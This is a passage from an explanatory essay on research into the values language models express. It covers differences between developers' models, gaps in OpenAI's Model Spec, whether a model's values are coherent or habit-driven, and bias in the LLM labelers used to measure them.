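where SD is the standard deviation across models. If six models score 5 on fairness and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold the researchers used for high disagreement. At least two models must be three points apart to reach it. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided the models more widely.

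Models from the same developer expressed similar values. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others, while OpenAI's expressed efficiency and professional excellence more often. On the same request, two Claude models tended to express the same values, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no such tendency. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it could compare models from the same developer only for Anthropic and OpenAI. For some values, the differences between models did not correspond to developer at all. For example, some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

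These comparisons exaggerate how different the models are overall, because they use only requests that divided the models, and the labeler listed what was distinctive about each reply. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) used a broader set of questions and found more agreement. Across 366,120 forced choices by eight models, four models ranked universalism first and the other four ranked security first, but all eight had both values in their top three.

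Models can disagree with one another and still each have coherent values, just as two people can. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence about a single model, Claude 4 Opus. They calculated how often it expressed one value given that it had expressed another, and took the high figures for each value paired with itself as a sign of consistency. But if a reply expresses honesty, the chance that the same reply expresses honesty is 100% by definition. A real test would compare the model's replies to different requests that involve the same conflict between values.

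### Gaps in the written rules

Part of the disagreement might come from the rules developers write for their models. Zhang and colleagues checked the replies of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document of principles and examples. Three models from different companies judged each reply, and the majority decided whether to flag it as breaking the rules or as ambiguous.

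| Requests | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column would rise even if the rules were perfect, because more varied replies are more likely to include one that breaks a rule. The last column is better evidence of a problem in the rules, because if five quite different replies all fail, there may be no reply that passes. All five failed for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. In one kind of case, a user asked for risky information that might have had a legitimate research use. Refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions", and answering broke the rules on safety.

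Outright contradictions can't explain most of the disagreement, since at least one model's response passed for about 90% of even the most divisive requests. Rules can also be too loose. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models refused, and all five refusals passed even though some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. Vague wording was a third problem. The three judges agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For example, they split over whether a homeschooling plan that left out evolution was factually accurate.

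In an online summary, Zhang and colleagues write that the models seemed to take "arbitrary positions" in these trade-offs. They caution that gaps in the rules may not be the only cause of the differences, since the models' training data and methods also differ.

*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values silently shape its answers, suggests that the style of the rules developers write for their models may also matter. Anthropic's constitution aims to cultivate good values and judgment, while OpenAI's document puts more weight on whose instructions take priority. Broad values like those in Anthropic's constitution might influence more of a model's answers. Claude models did show more of this influence than GPT-5.5 in a task about donations. But in a task about choosing activities, Claude models that reasoned at length showed none and GPT-5.5 showed some, so the style of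 the rules can't be the whole explanation.

### One set of values or several habits

A model that is warm in one conversation and severe in the next may have incoherent values, or it may be applying the same values to different situations. Researchers cannot tell which by counting the values it expresses.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to comment on their poems. Half write for fun and half are entering a competition. The model encourages 400 of the hobbyists (80%) and 150 of the competitors (30%), and mostly criticizes the rest. It may have a single aim, to help each writer get what they want from the poem, since praise keeps a hobbyist writing and criticism improves a competition entry. Or it may have two unrelated habits, praising poems when the word "hobby" appears and criticizing them when the word "competition" does. Both explanations predict the same counts, so even a million more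 conversations of the same kind would not show which is correct.

To separate them, an experimenter has to write requests in which the words and the writer's purpose point in different directions.

| Request | Encouragement if the model has one aim | Encouragement if it has two habits |
|---|---|---|
| A hobby poem | 80% | 80% |
| A competition entry | 30% | 30% |
| A poem written for fun by someone whose sister won a competition | 80% | 30% |
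| "My hobby poem", which judges will read on Friday | 30% | 80% |

If the model had two habits, it would respond in opposite ways to writers who want the same thing, because of a word unrelated to what they want. The experimenter must decide in advance which differences matter, as when fitting a utility function. Otherwise, any change in behavior could pass as sensitivity to context.

The same approach would work for the business plan. Politeness differs between languages, so a model with a single set of values could still use a warmer tone in Hindi. But if, given identical figures, the model advised the Hindi speaker to invest and the Russian speaker not to, politeness would not explain the difference.

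Existing experiments provide parts of such a test. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts that present opposite sides of a public debate, and checks whether a model takes the same stance on both. Models varied widely in how consistently they did so. But a model that ignored context altogether would do well on this benchmark, so it needs a second set of prompts for which the answer should change.

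In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assigned ten models a role on one side of a conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute about surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most when its role favored that value, less when it had no role, and least when its role opposed it. The changes were orderly, but any model that follows instructions would produce them, whatever its values.

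*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports results closer to the two-habits explanation. Large models often overreacted to particular wording, but barely changed their judgments in scenarios where people changed theirs substantially. The paper calls this "pattern-based mimicry". That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a model could apply one set of values consistently and still differ from people about which circumstances matter.

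### Who labels the values

In both of Anthropic's studies, a Claude model labeled the values in Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues had people check the labels for 80 conversations, and the reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases. But the reviewers saw the labels before making their judgments, and the researchers did not test whether two people would agree. The researchers also found that the labeler could confuse what a model writes with what it values. If a user asks for a prayer, the labeler may list "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values.

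A labeler might also detect warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, as The Decoder reports, could not rule out some remaining bias. Anthropic also says its results match the models' reputations, with Sonnet 4.6 known as warm and Opus 4.7 as rigorous. Some of those descriptions came from Anthropic itself, so the match is not independent confirmation.

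The comparison across developers has a similar weakness. Its list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models wrote the scales and did much of the scoring. The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. When Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 checked the same replies against OpenAI's rules, Claude flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%.

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's studies, because the conversations are private. Even Anthropic's researchers usually saw only totals, so they could not easily compare conversations that differ in only one respect. Outsiders can instead write their own realistic requests, as the independent researcher Parham Pourdavood (2026) did in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* He put 55 questions from an international survey to Claude Sonnet, both directly and as requests for advice, and found that its answers most resembled those of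 people in Northern Europe and English-speaking countries.

Researchers could also send the public WildChat requests to models from several developers, then have human raters and each developer's models label all the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If Claude's replies stood out for ethical responsibility only when another Claude model did the labeling, that would be stronger evidence about the labeler than about Claude's values.
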